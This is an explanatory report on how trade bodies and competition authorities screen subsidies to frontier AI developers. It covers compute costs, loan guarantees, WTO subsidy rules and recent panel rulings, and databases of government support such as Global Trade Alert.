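# Screening subsidies to frontier AI development for review

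## What a subsidy to frontier AI is, and what screening it involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best-known developers. The work costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments and large technology firms help pay for it. A subsidy is support from a government, or from a body it directs, on better terms than the market would offer. Similar help from a private company is "firm support", which falls under different law.

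Subsidies to frontier AI can distort competition, lead other states to match them, or speed up work that carries risks for outsiders. Trade bodies, competition authorities and governments therefore screen them. They begin with a short preliminary review, after which officials clear a measure, drop it, or refer it for an in-depth investigation.

### What the money pays for

Most spending on frontier AI development goes on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models). Epoch AI, a research organisation, broke down the 2025 spending of three developers. Compute accounted for about 57% of costs at MiniMax and 62% at Z.ai, while staff accounted for 15% and 23%, according to the two Chinese companies' stock-market filings. Epoch estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute out of total costs of $9.7 billion. The total was based on press reports and proved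 too low. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* gives an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, which implies 2025 costs of about $12.65 billion.

Spending on compute has grown a great deal since. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the spending for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is three times the 2025 level according to Epoch AI.

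A reviewer who compares a subsidy only with the cost of a model can badly overestimate how much of a developer's work it pays for. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs behind released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A $500 million grant would have covered about a tenth of that year's research compute, though it could look like enough to pay for a whole generation of models.

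Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71% use of capacity assumed in Epoch AI's cost model, electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the annual cost, including power for cooling and other overheads. Cutting the interest rate by three percentage points on $38 billion of debt would save $1.1 billion a year. A government can therefore give a developer more by improving its borrowing terms than by providing free electricity.

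### The forms support takes

A grant is the simplest form of subsidy, in which the government pays and asks for no repayment. Tax relief lets the developer keep money it would otherwise owe, and it is easy to overlook because the government pays nothing out. Most US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so Epoch AI's cost model sets the tax at zero. Many local governments also reduce property tax for large sites, though the published agreements are often incomplete and hard to compare.

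States can also finance a developer by lending to it, buying its shares, or guaranteeing its loans, which means promising to pay the lender if the developer cannot. Susan Aaronson, who studies trade and data governance at George Washington University, has collected a number of such schemes. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) cites a Saudi announcement of March 2024 that the kingdom would put $40 billion of its sovereign wealth fund into AI developers at home and abroad.

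Support in kind matters more in AI than in most industries, because compute is the scarce input. About seventeen Chinese city governments pledged "computing vouchers" that start-ups can spend on time in state-run data centres. The European Union buys and operates supercomputers in what it calls AI factories, and Aaronson reports that only European entities may use them. In January 2024 the United States began a pilot that gives researchers in the country access to computing power, data and models. Cheap land and power are also support in kind. So is a purchase commitment, in which a ministry promises to buy a developer's output for some years. If the price is generous, the developer gains from every sale, and even at an ordinary price the contract can help it get a bank loan.

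Private firms use several of the same instruments. A cloud company may give a developer credits, which are free computing time, or invest in it and receive much of the money back in purchases. The usual example is Amazon, which invested about $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments from 2023 before adding more this year, according to Fortune (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that by the time of the prospectus Amazon had invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The article notes that critics have called such arrangements "circular deals". The label fits only in part. The promised purchases are more than three times what Amazon has invested and committed, so most of the money must come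 from elsewhere.

Firms give guarantees too. In a deal called Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt.

### Four questions

A first review of any of these measures has to determine whether there is support, whether it confers a benefit, whether it is selective, and whether it could do enough harm to justify a full investigation.

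To decide whether a government has given support, lawyers look for a financial contribution. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* includes grants, loans, equity, guarantees, tax that a government chooses not to collect, the provision of goods and services other than general infrastructure, and purchases of goods. A city's computing voucher would qualify, but Broadcom's backing for Anthropic's chips would not unless a government had entrusted or directed Broadcom, a private company, to provide the guarantee. A teaching page from Occidental College makes the same point about private support, using the example of a charity that helps African coffee growers. Some of the strongest help a state can give also falls outside the definition. US export controls on advanced chips favour American developers by holding back Chinese ones, but the government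 gives no one money or services.

The benefit is how much better off the recipient is than it would be on market terms. A government loan to a developer at the rate a private bank would charge is a financial contribution but confers no benefit. The same is broadly true when a sovereign fund buys shares on the same terms as private investors in the same funding round. If a developer gets free time on a public supercomputer, the benefit is roughly what a commercial data centre would have charged for it.

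It can be harder to tell who ends up with the benefit. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theoretical model of a developer that licenses its AI model, a "deployer" that adapts it into a product, and a rival developer that arrives later. With no subsidy, the developer may keep its fee low so that the deployer gains experience with its AI model and stays when the rival appears. A subsidy for each use makes a high fee more attractive. In some conditions, the developer then raises the fee by more than the subsidy and discloses less about its AI model, which leaves the deployer worse off than with no subsidy. In others, a small subsidy leaves both developers, the deployer and consumers better off. The paper does not test this against data, so it shows only that the effect is possible. Still, a reviewer of computing vouchers should ask whether data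 centres raised their rents after the vouchers began.

Trade law calls selectivity "specificity", meaning that the support is limited to certain firms, industries or regions. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US government explainer, describes a specific subsidy as one that only one company or a special group of companies receives. A credit reserved for AI laboratories is clearly specific, while a tax credit that every firm with research spending gets automatically is not, even if a frontier developer claims a great deal of it. Other rules look neutral but benefit few firms. For example, a state might offer relief to any company that builds a data centre above one gigawatt, but at $38 billion a site, very few companies could ever use it. In such cases, the WTO text lets an investigator look beyond the rule's wording and consider who has used the programme, who received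 disproportionately large amounts, and how officials exercised their discretion.

Harm is the broadest of the four. Its most familiar form is distortion, a change in competition that favours the recipient over its rivals. Subsidised developers might undercut rivals on price or outbid them for chips. Outbidding is plausible because Anthropic reports that demand from its customers exceeds the compute it has. Reviewers who look only at prices could miss it.

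Non-price harm is damage that does not show up in prices, such as reduced security, innovation or safety. If a subsidised model drove out a competitor whose product was harder to hack, customers might pay less but be more exposed to attacks.

Two harms reach beyond the market. One is a strategic externality, which is harm that one state's support does to other states by changing their relative power or pushing them to respond. If one country guarantees the debt of its leading developer and a neighbour then feels obliged to fund one of its own, the neighbour's taxpayers bear part of the cost of the first country's decision. The idea is close to the "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy, which the economist Joan Robinson defined in the 1930s as one "designed to benefit one nation at the expense of the rest", but a strategic externality need not be intended. Aaronson thinks public computing schemes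 like the European and American ones are meant to help domestic developers and not to distort trade, though they may still distort it if they exclude foreigners.

A safety externality is a risk of accident or misuse that falls on people other than the developer and its funder. For example, cheap state credit could let a developer release a model before testing is finished, and criminals could then use the model to break into a hospital's network. The harm would fall on the hospital and its patients, who had no part in the loan or the release.

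### An invented guarantee

Answering the second question requires numbers, and a loan guarantee shows how uncertain they can be. In a hypothetical case, a developer borrows $10 billion for ten years and repays the principal at the end. Lenders would charge 9% interest without a state guarantee, but charge 6% with one. The developer pays the state an annual fee of 1% of the loan for the guarantee.

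Without the guarantee the developer would pay $900 million a year in interest. With it, the developer pays $600 million in interest and $100 million in fees. The benefit is the difference:

$10 billion × (9% − 6% − 1%) = $200 million a year

Ten annual savings of $200 million are worth less than $2 billion today, because most of them arrive late. At a discount rate of 9% the present value is

$200 million × (1 − 1.09⁻¹⁰) / 0.09 ≈ $1.28 billion

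The state collects $100 million a year and pays nothing unless the developer defaults, so its budget would show income rather than spending on AI.

For this calculation, EU officials first look for the market price of a similar guarantee and compare the interest rates with and without a guarantee only if no such price exists, according to Lexxion, a legal publisher that specialises in EU state aid rules. The EU also discounts at a base rate plus one percentage point. If the base rate were 3%, the discount rate would be 4% and the same $200 million a year would be worth $1.62 billion, about a quarter more.

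The 9% rate is a larger source of uncertainty. Nobody can observe it, because the unguaranteed loan was never made. The developer has an incentive to argue that banks would have lent at 8%, and a rival will argue for 11%.

| Rate without the guarantee | Benefit per year | Present value, discounted at 9% | Present value, discounted at the disputed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 8% | $100 million | $0.64 billion | $0.67 billion |
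| 9% | $200 million | $1.28 billion | $1.28 billion |
| 10% | $300 million | $1.93 billion | $1.84 billion |
| 11% | $400 million | $2.57 billion | $2.36 billion |

A change of one percentage point raises or lowers the annual benefit by half. At 7% there is no benefit, so the measure drops out of the review at the second question.

Such disputes are normal in guarantee cases. The European Commission's *Commission finds State aid rules on guarantees still relevant* reports that in most of the guarantee cases the Commission assesses, the state acts alone and no reliable market benchmark exists. Governments therefore construct substitutes. One method, described in Lexxion's *The Gross-Grant Equivalent of State Aid in Public Guarantees*, calculates the cost of the risk as the probability of default times the share of the loan that the guarantor would lose, then adds administrative costs. For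 a scheme that covers many borrowers, it also adds a capital charge, normally 0.32% of the guaranteed amount. If the invented developer has a 5% chance of default each year and the state would lose 60% of the loan, the risk costs 3% a year, which matches the gap between 9% and 6%. If the chance of default is 4%, the fair price falls to 2.4%, the annual benefit to $140 million and the present value to $0.90 billion. The method shifts the dispute from interest rates to the chance of default, and frontier developers have too short a history to settle it.

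Private guarantees such as Broadcom's would help provide the missing benchmark if the parties disclosed the price. Even then, Broadcom's premium could understate what a disinterested guarantor would charge, because Broadcom sells chips and a supplier may guarantee a customer's debt cheaply to win the order.

### Two ways to get a first review wrong

Suppose the authority investigates in depth only when the benefit exceeds $1 billion in present value. The hypothetical guarantee exceeds that threshold if the unguaranteed rate is 9% but not if it is 8%. The preliminary review can then send a harmless measure to a full investigation or clear a harmful one.

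Lowering the threshold produces more needless investigations, which take officials away from serious cases and delay developers that need to move quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, a rise the company links to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year. A year's delay to a loan could leave a developer far behind its competitors even if the authority eventually approves every term.

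A higher threshold lets more harmful measures escape review, and these are hard to reverse. CNA reports that many of Anthropic's compute agreements are non-cancelable or require payment regardless of use. An authority that discovered its mistake two years later could withdraw a guarantee or demand repayment, but the chips would already be running and the developer would have trained its models. Governments can also avoid review by splitting their support into a land deal, a tax abatement and a voucher scheme that each fall below the threshold.

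Another weakness of a dollar threshold is that it ranks measures by the size of the benefit, which need not match the size of the harm. In this example, a $50 million grant for research into automated hacking would fall far below the threshold, yet the safety externality from a leaked result could exceed that of a $10 billion loan for ordinary data centres.

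## Trade law and dispute rulings

The main international law on subsidies is the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (SCM Agreement). It has bound every WTO member since 1995 and has no expiry date, as the International Trade Administration notes. A government that believes a foreign subsidy is hurting its industry can bring a dispute at the WTO, where a panel of trade experts rules on whether the subsidy is lawful. It can also charge a countervailing duty, an extra tariff on the subsidised import that offsets the subsidy. It must investigate first, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

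### Which subsidies break the rules

The agreement applies only to support that involves a financial contribution, confers a benefit and is specific. Support for certain firms in a designated region counts as specific, so a tax holiday for data centres in one district would be specific. A cut to a state's general rate of company tax is not a specific subsidy, even if data-centre owners gain the most from it.

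Article 3 prohibits subsidies that are conditional on exports or on the use of domestic rather than imported goods. A complaining state does not have to prove that the subsidy caused harm, and a government that loses the case must withdraw it without delay. A city that gave computing vouchers only for data centres fitted with domestically made chips would probably break the rule on domestic goods, even if the start-up using the voucher sold only a chatbot, because the text does not require the recipient to sell goods. An export condition can exist in fact without appearing in any contract, for example if a ministry lends cheaply to a server maker because it expects foreign sales. The fact that the company exports is not enough on its own to establish such a condition.

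Most other specific subsidies are lawful until they cause "adverse effects" to another member. These include injury to a domestic industry and "serious prejudice", which covers cases where the subsidised product displaces a rival's exports, significantly undercuts its price or takes its sales. A complainant can win even if the subsidised product is losing market share, provided the share would have fallen faster without the subsidy. That comparison requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult to make in a market that changes as quickly as AI hardware. A government that loses such a case may keep the subsidy if it removes the harm.

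These tests handle non-price harms poorly. Officials who assess injury must consider investment, productivity and the ability to raise capital as well as prices, so they can account for some of the damage to a rival's innovation. Safety is not one of the listed factors. If a subsidy led a chipmaker to sell processors with weak security, other states would have no claim unless the subsidy also harmed a competing producer.

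For its first five years, the agreement protected some research subsidies from challenge. A government could pay up to 75% of the cost of industrial research and up to 50% of the cost of "pre-competitive development", which covered work up to a first prototype that could not be used commercially. This protection lapsed on 1 January 2000, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

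Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. If all of that had counted as industrial research, a government could have paid nearly $3.4 billion of it without risking a challenge. Final training runs would have been harder to classify as industrial research, because they produce something a company can sell almost at once. The old text also required research equipment to have no other use, which would have excluded a cluster of chips used both to run experiments and to serve customers.

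### How a national authority opens a case

A countervailing-duty case normally begins with a written application from domestic companies that make the competing product. The application must include evidence of the subsidy, of injury to their industry, and of a causal link between the two. For servers, this might include a foreign budget document, figures on rising imports, and records of sales lost to cheaper machines. Applicants need only provide evidence reasonably available to them, but unsupported assertions are not enough. Officials then check whether the evidence is accurate and adequate, which is trade law's version of a preliminary review. In special circumstances, officials can start a case on their own initiative, but they need the same three kinds of evidence. Before opening a case, they must invite the exporting country's government to talks.

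The authority must also establish that the domestic industry supports the case. The producers in favor must account for more than half of the output of all producers that take a side, and for at least a quarter of all domestic output. The table applies both tests to an invented industry.

| Share of output in favour | Share against | Share silent | Support among those taking a side | Can the case open? |
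|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| 24% | 0% | 76% | 100% | No, supporters produce less than a quarter of output |
| 40% | 45% | 15% | 47% | No, opponents outweigh supporters |

Domestic producers of AI chips are hard to count because Nvidia designs its processors in California but relies mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. Officials may exclude a producer from the domestic industry if it imports the product itself, so whether a case goes ahead could depend on whether Nvidia is counted. AI developers are not counted, because they buy chips and do not make them. They would often oppose a duty that raised their costs, and officials must at least let industrial users submit information.

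If the subsidy is worth less than 1% of the product's value, the authority must end the case immediately. For exports from developing countries, it must do so at 2% or below. Suppose the recipient of the invented loan guarantee sold $25 billion of servers a year. Its annual benefit of $200 million would equal 0.8% of sales, and the case would end. If investigators decided that banks would have charged 10% rather than 9% without the guarantee, the benefit would be $300 million, or 1.2%, and the case would continue. For a company with sales of $5 billion, the same $200 million would be a 4% subsidy. A percentage threshold therefore lets large recipients accept far more money before anyone investigates.

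The full investigation should take a year and may not exceed 18 months. After 60 days, officials can charge a provisional duty for up to four months if their early findings confirm both subsidy and injury.

### Whether an AI model is a good or a service

The SCM Agreement is part of the WTO's rules on trade in goods. It defines a countervailing duty in terms of subsidies on "merchandise", and its tests for harm compare one product with a "like product". Chips and servers clearly qualify, but most people who use a frontier model never receive a product in this sense. A company in Brazil that uses Claude sends text to a data centre over the internet and pays by how much the model processes. Nothing passes through customs, so officials have no shipment on which to charge a duty.

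A separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, covers trade in services. Its members promised to negotiate on subsidies but have never agreed on rules comparable to those for goods. A government that has promised foreign suppliers equal treatment in a sector may have to let them share in its subsidies there. This obligation does not help a developer that loses customers in a third country to a subsidised rival. The United States can respond to foreign practices in services under Section 301 of its Trade Act, but it does so outside the SCM Agreement.

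WTO members have never settled how to classify digital products, so a complainant could still argue that a model is a good. The argument would be strongest for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes. The user downloads a file, keeps it and runs it on their own machines, much as an earlier customer might have imported software on a disc. It seems arbitrary for the law to treat the two differently because there is no longer a disc. A hosted model such as Claude has a much stronger case for being a service, because the supplier does all the computing and the customer receives only the answers. Even if open-weight models were goods, a duty on them would achieve little, because developers give many of them away and a duty set as a percentage of the price would collect nothing on those.

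The gap depends on what the recipient sells, not what the government provides. Free computing time for a company that makes robots can count as a subsidy to the robots, even though computing time is a service. Duties can also offset support that reaches a product "indirectly", which might include a subsidy to an AI developer that supplies the robot maker cheaply. Investigators would have to show how much of the benefit the developer had passed on. In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer sometimes passes on nothing and raises its fee.

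A duty on chips has the opposite weakness. If a state sells cheap chips to its own developers and they use them at home to serve customers abroad, the chips never cross a border, so the duty doesn't apply. A foreign government can tax any chips that do arrive, but this raises costs for its own developers and doesn't affect the subsidised developers.

### The ruling on American tax credits

A WTO panel considered the rule on domestic goods in a dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises clean energy. Renewable energy projects could earn a bonus tax credit if all their steel and iron and enough of their manufactured components came from the United States. The required share of components started at 40% and was due to reach 55%. China complained in March 2024, and the panel ruled in its favour on 30 January 2026 (DS623).

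The United States did not contest that the bonus broke the rules, but relied on the public morals exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods. The US Trade Representative's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2025) presents the dispute as a matter of fairness and of the American right to respond to another member's non-market policies.

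Naidu describes how the panel rejected this defence after looking at how Congress had designed the credits and what politicians had said about them. Ministers and senators had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing, and none had presented the law in moral terms. A project built with foreign steel still received the basic credit, which would make little sense if the government considered buying that steel immoral. The bonus also excluded steel from Canada, Japan and the European Union, although the United States regarded them as sharing its objections to the practices in question.

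China cited an executive order on AI "dominance" and the CHIPS and Science Act, a law meant to restore American leadership in semiconductors, to show that the United States also intervened in markets. The panel found that such evidence "cast doubt" on the claim that American public morals condemn all non-market conduct. A government that promotes an AI subsidy as a way to beat foreign competitors may therefore find it hard to give a panel a different reason later.

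For frontier AI, the ruling matters most when a government attaches hardware conditions to a subsidy. A tax credit for data centres that rises when the servers are American-made has the same design as the energy bonus and would be equally vulnerable if the centre's owner were foreign. The ruling is less helpful when a state pays for a project in another country. Suppose a Gulf state's fund lent cheaply to a developer in France on condition that it used French chips. The agreement does not make clear whose goods are "domestic" when the funder and the recipient are in different countries. If the fund instead required the developer to buy chips from the Gulf state, a complainant would do better to call the loan an export subsidy, since it would depend on the lending country exporting chips. Because of the American concession, the panel had little need to explore how far the rule on domestic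 goods reaches.

The case took 22 months. At its recent pace, Anthropic's spending on compute would grow more than tenfold in that time.

### The security exception

Governments are more likely to defend AI subsidies on security grounds than on moral ones. Article XXI(b) of the GATT allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or come during a war or another emergency in international relations. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception applies to claims under the SCM Agreement.

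In the Inflation Reduction Act dispute, the United States invoked the exception to defend a rule that excluded certain foreign entities from its clean vehicle credit. Congress then ended the credit and China withdrew its claims about it, so the panel did not rule on the exception.

The United States holds that each state is the sole judge of its own security, and that a panel should only note that a government has invoked the security exception. A reasonable argument for this is that a government may rely on intelligence it cannot show to a panel of three trade experts, and few governments would accept their verdict on a military threat anyway. Frontier AI strengthens the argument, because a model that helps companies find flaws in their software could also help an army find them in an enemy's.

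Dual use is also the best reason for some outside check, because almost any subsidy to a frontier developer has a possible military use and a government could exempt them all just by mentioning security. Panels in disputes over Russian transit restrictions and American steel and aluminium tariffs found that they could review whether a government had met the security exception's minimum conditions. Under that approach, a grant for military hacking tools has a good chance of qualifying. A tax break for a commercial data centre would need a closer connection to military supply or an actual emergency, and a general wish to lead in AI would probably not be enough.

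In March 2026 the United States asked members to adopt its reading as an official interpretation, covering the treaties on services and intellectual property as well as goods. Naidu points out that adoption would need a three-quarters majority rather than the usual consensus. She opposes the proposal because only powerful states could make much use of the exception. A small country that invoked it would still have to worry about how its larger trading partners might respond.

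### Support that crosses a border

Money for AI often comes from another country, as in the Saudi plan to invest in developers abroad. The fullest legal analysis of cross-border subsidies comes from DS616, a dispute in which Indonesia challenged EU duties on its stainless steel. The WTO circulated the panel's report on 2 October 2025.

The steelmaker operated in an industrial park at Morowali in Indonesia. The European Commission found that it had received loans from Chinese state banks, and equipment and capital from Chinese shareholders and an investment fund. The Commission put the subsidy rate of this support at 7.92%. It attributed the money to Indonesia, though it could have treated it as a Chinese subsidy. The Commission reasoned that Indonesia had wanted a steel industry and had given Chinese companies access to its nickel ore on condition that Chinese finance came with them. It concluded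 that Indonesia had "induced" China's support and adopted it as its own, an idea it took from the international law on when states are responsible for each other's acts.

Indonesia replied that the SCM Agreement lists every way a government can provide a financial contribution, and that persuading another government is not on the list. The panel agreed that the list is closed, according to New Kerala's *WTO Ruling on Cross-Border Subsidies Sparks Trade Law Debate* (2026), which covers a discussion among trade lawyers in New Delhi. A TPM newsletter (2025) adds that the Commission had based its attribution entirely on inducement.

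The panel ruled narrowly. It did not decide whether a country may charge duties to offset a subsidy that one state gives in another's territory, because both sides agreed that the case did not raise the question. It also accepted that one state's support might be attributable to another on different facts. Rubini (2026), in *WTO Panel Report, European Union — Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Stainless Steel*, approves of the panel's cautious reading of the subsidy rules but objects that the panel left wider rules of attribution possible.

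Suppose a Gulf state's fund makes a cheap loan to a server maker in Malaysia, and European producers lose sales. After this ruling, the EU could not treat the loan as a Malaysian subsidy merely because Malaysia had asked for it. If Malaysia also supplied free land or power, the EU could act against that support, because Malaysia would have provided it directly.

A complaint against the Gulf state itself looks more promising. Indonesia told the panel that it did not rule out a direct WTO challenge to China's contributions. However, the agreement's test for specificity is whether a subsidy favours certain firms "within the jurisdiction of the granting authority", and a Malaysian factory is outside a Gulf state's jurisdiction. A panel could read that phrase strictly and find that no cross-border subsidy is specific. Australia, a third party in the steel case, warned against readings that would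 leave states unable to act against subsidies designed to avoid the rules. Its concern is understandable, since a strict reading would let a government escape the agreement by building the factory in another country.

If the Malaysian company offered an AI model over the internet instead of making servers, the goods and services problem would also apply. Cheap foreign state money for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would fall into both gaps.

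A panel also took a narrow view in a 2025 case on Indonesian biodiesel. Third World Network, an advocacy group that reports on trade talks, explains that Indonesia taxed exports of palm oil, which encouraged producers to sell it more cheaply at home. The panel rejected the Commission's argument that Indonesia had in effect directed private firms to supply its biodiesel makers. A foreign government would face the same objection if it argued that American export controls subsidise developers by making chips cheaper at home, unless American officials had told chipmakers whom to supply and on what terms.

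### Appeals to a court that does not sit

Neither the tax-credit ruling nor the stainless-steel ruling has legal force, because the losing side appealed in both cases. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of judges for years, so an appeal now suspends a ruling indefinitely. The EU appealed the steel decision on 24 November 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *EU appeals WTO ruling in Indonesia steel standoff* (2025). WTO Center's *European Union*, which lists the case documents, shows a further appeal notice from Indonesia on 2 December. The United States appealed the tax-credit decision in late February 2026, according to The Daily Star's *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*.

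Some WTO members have set up an alternative system that handles appeals by arbitration. The EU said it had repeatedly invited Indonesia to join and that, after Indonesia declined, it had no choice but to appeal to the frozen court. Indonesia called the appeal "appalling".

The two panel reports remain useful as careful readings of the text, and officials who design or challenge an AI subsidy will study them. But the reports put little pressure on a government that has already decided to ignore them. Countervailing duties have therefore become more important, because a national authority can still investigate and charge a duty, and the exporting country has no reliable way to stop it.

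### What governments report

An authority looking for foreign subsidies could in principle start with what the governments paying them report. Under Article 25, members must notify the WTO of every specific subsidy, giving its form, amount, purpose and duration, and enough data for others to judge its effect on trade. Notifying a subsidy is not an admission that it is unlawful. If a government leaves something out, another member can ask about it and then raise it in the WTO's subsidies committee.

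Compliance with WTO subsidy reporting is poor. The committee's chair, Jungsoo Hur, said on 30 April 2026 that 100 members, well over half of the membership, had not filed their notifications for 2025. Notifications were also still missing from 78 members for 2023 and from 80 for 2021, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

These totals overstate the problem for frontier AI in one respect, because the committee was already reviewing 2025 notifications from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada, where most of the leading developers are based. Saudi Arabia was not on the list for that meeting.

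The larger difficulty is that even a complete notification can leave out some support. The duty covers subsidies that members grant or maintain "within their territories", so a state could argue that it need not report a cheap loan to a developer abroad. It could also argue that support for a hosted model is support for a service and therefore outside the agreement. A company that wants to bring a countervailing-duty case will usually have to find evidence elsewhere, such as in budgets, stock-market filings and local development agreements.

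### Proposals for new rules

The EU wants WTO members to rewrite parts of this system. It submitted three papers on 13 July 2026, covering subsidies and industrial policy, the WTO's founding principles, and its governance. The EU's main complaint is that extensive state intervention creates overcapacity and harms other members, according to EUROMETAL's *EU submits proposals to reform WTO to reflect global economic realities*. In *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU promises further contributions as the talks develop.

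An earlier EU submission, from January, was more specific. In it, the EU criticised unlimited state guarantees and hidden support through state-owned companies, and proposed better legal treatment for notified subsidies than for unnotified ones. This could be valuable for AI, because a government that discloses a generous guarantee now gains little and may attract a complaint.

Most developing countries oppose the reform agenda, according to Third World Network. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports that the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan struggled to make progress in talks on 29 July, and names India, China, Pakistan, Brazil and the African Group among the developing countries involved. Separately, in the *EU Statement at the 8th Trade Policy Review of India* (EEAS, 2026), the EU urges India to notify its subsidies on time and to stop opposing a trade initiative that many members support.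 Even if willing countries negotiate subsidy rules among themselves, India could keep the agreement out of the WTO's rulebook, because adding it requires consensus.

Part of the objection is that rich countries break the existing rules and then ask for stricter ones. Brazil has suggested that members begin by promising not to file appeals with a court that cannot hear them. The Inflation Reduction Act case supports this argument, since the United States admitted the breach, lost on its only defence and still faces no pressure to comply. But developing countries misuse appeals too. By Naidu's count, they have filed more than half of the appeals that remain unheard.

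African governments also object that strict rules would deny poorer countries the tools that richer ones used to industrialise. They want members to revive the lapsed protection for research, regional and environmental subsidies and raise its ceilings. They are right to worry about unequal budgets. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax provisions would cost $825 billion over ten years, a sum no developing country could match through similar tax credits.

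For frontier AI, a revived research exemption could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The original exemption protected rich and poor governments alike, and a 75% allowance is most valuable to a state that can afford three-quarters of a leading laboratory's research costs. Members could avoid this by limiting the exemption to developing countries, as Naidu recommends for rules on local content.

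The EU's focus on overcapacity also fits frontier AI badly at present. Overcapacity is a common complaint in steel, where subsidised mills can flood a market and push down prices. While compute is scarce, rules against surplus production would miss the harm a subsidised developer does by outbidding its rivals for chips. The rules would also not cover services unless members agreed to extend them beyond goods.

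## Databases of government support

Governments report so little to the WTO that anyone looking for foreign subsidies usually has to start with data from other sources. One large database, Global Trade Alert, is a public record of trade policy compiled from government announcements. Another, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, contains estimates of the support that companies receive.

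### How Global Trade Alert records a subsidy

Global Trade Alert began in June 2009, during the financial crisis, and is now an initiative of the St. Gallen Endowment, a Swiss non-profit. According to its *About Us* page, its staff follow more than 60 markets and link each entry to an official source. *Corporate Subsidies & Global Trade Rules* (Evenett, 2025) counts over 43,000 subsidy awards and changes in subsidy policy since November 2008. Evenett, who founded the endowment, says that in 99% of cases the evidence was an official source or a legally required disclosure by the recipient. Company disclosures can reveal support that the government never announced.

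A measure is included only if it is a credible action and makes a meaningful change. A funded grant programme should therefore qualify, but a minister's speech about wanting a national AI champion should not. For subsidies, staff look for state resources that go selectively to businesses, whether state-owned or private.

Staff then code the instrument, the dates, the level of government, the eligible firms, and the sectors and products affected. They use the product codes to identify which trading partners sell competing goods. They also rate the measure by whether they expect it to strengthen the recipient against foreign rivals.

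The Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in scientific research, is a typical case. Global Trade Alert's *Department of Energy announces USD 293 million for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the funding as a single measure, rated "certainly harmful" and in force from 17 March 2026. The entry classifies the measure as a financial grant from the national government, open to "all" firms, and links it to 35 sectors and 232 products.

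The rating is a prediction about competition. Nobody had measured any harm, and nobody could have received any money by 17 March. The U.S. Department of Energy's notice published that day, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026), invited teams from national laboratories, industry and universities to apply, with deadlines in April and May. Small awards would be worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years.

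A reviewer screening for subsidies to frontier AI could reasonably drop this measure after a preliminary review. The largest award is $5 million a year, which is trivial for a leading developer, and the money is for applying AI to problems such as nuclear energy and critical materials. Some of it might still reach a developer if the winning teams paid to use its models.

### The shift towards strategic technologies

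Global Trade Alert also built a narrower database of industrial policy with the International Monetary Fund. Global Trade Alert's *New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO)* (2026) explains that staff tag each measure with strategic sectors from a fixed list, including semiconductors, critical raw materials, dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses), low-carbon technologies and some digital services. They also record the government's stated motive where official documents give one. For 2009 to 2020, they used language models to infer motives from the descriptions of measures. An apparent rise in security motives after 2020 could therefore come partly from the change of method.

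The figures on sectors don't have this problem. In *Subsidising the Chokepoint*, Martín Espejo (2026) used the database to count the subsidy measures that covered at least one dual-use item or advanced technology product.

| Period | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–16 | 85% | 50% | 33% |
| 2017–19 | at least 90% | 50% or less | 57% |
| 2020–22 | at least 90% | 50% or less | 76% |
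| 2023–24 | at least 90% | 75% | about 76% |
| 2025–26 | 98% | 70% | 76% |

These are shares of measures, so a $5 million grant counts as much as a $5 billion one. A broad programme counts as strategic even if only one of the products it covers is on the list. The American rise is probably real, since it fits the chip and clean-energy laws that Congress passed in 2022, but the table does not show how much more money went to these industries.

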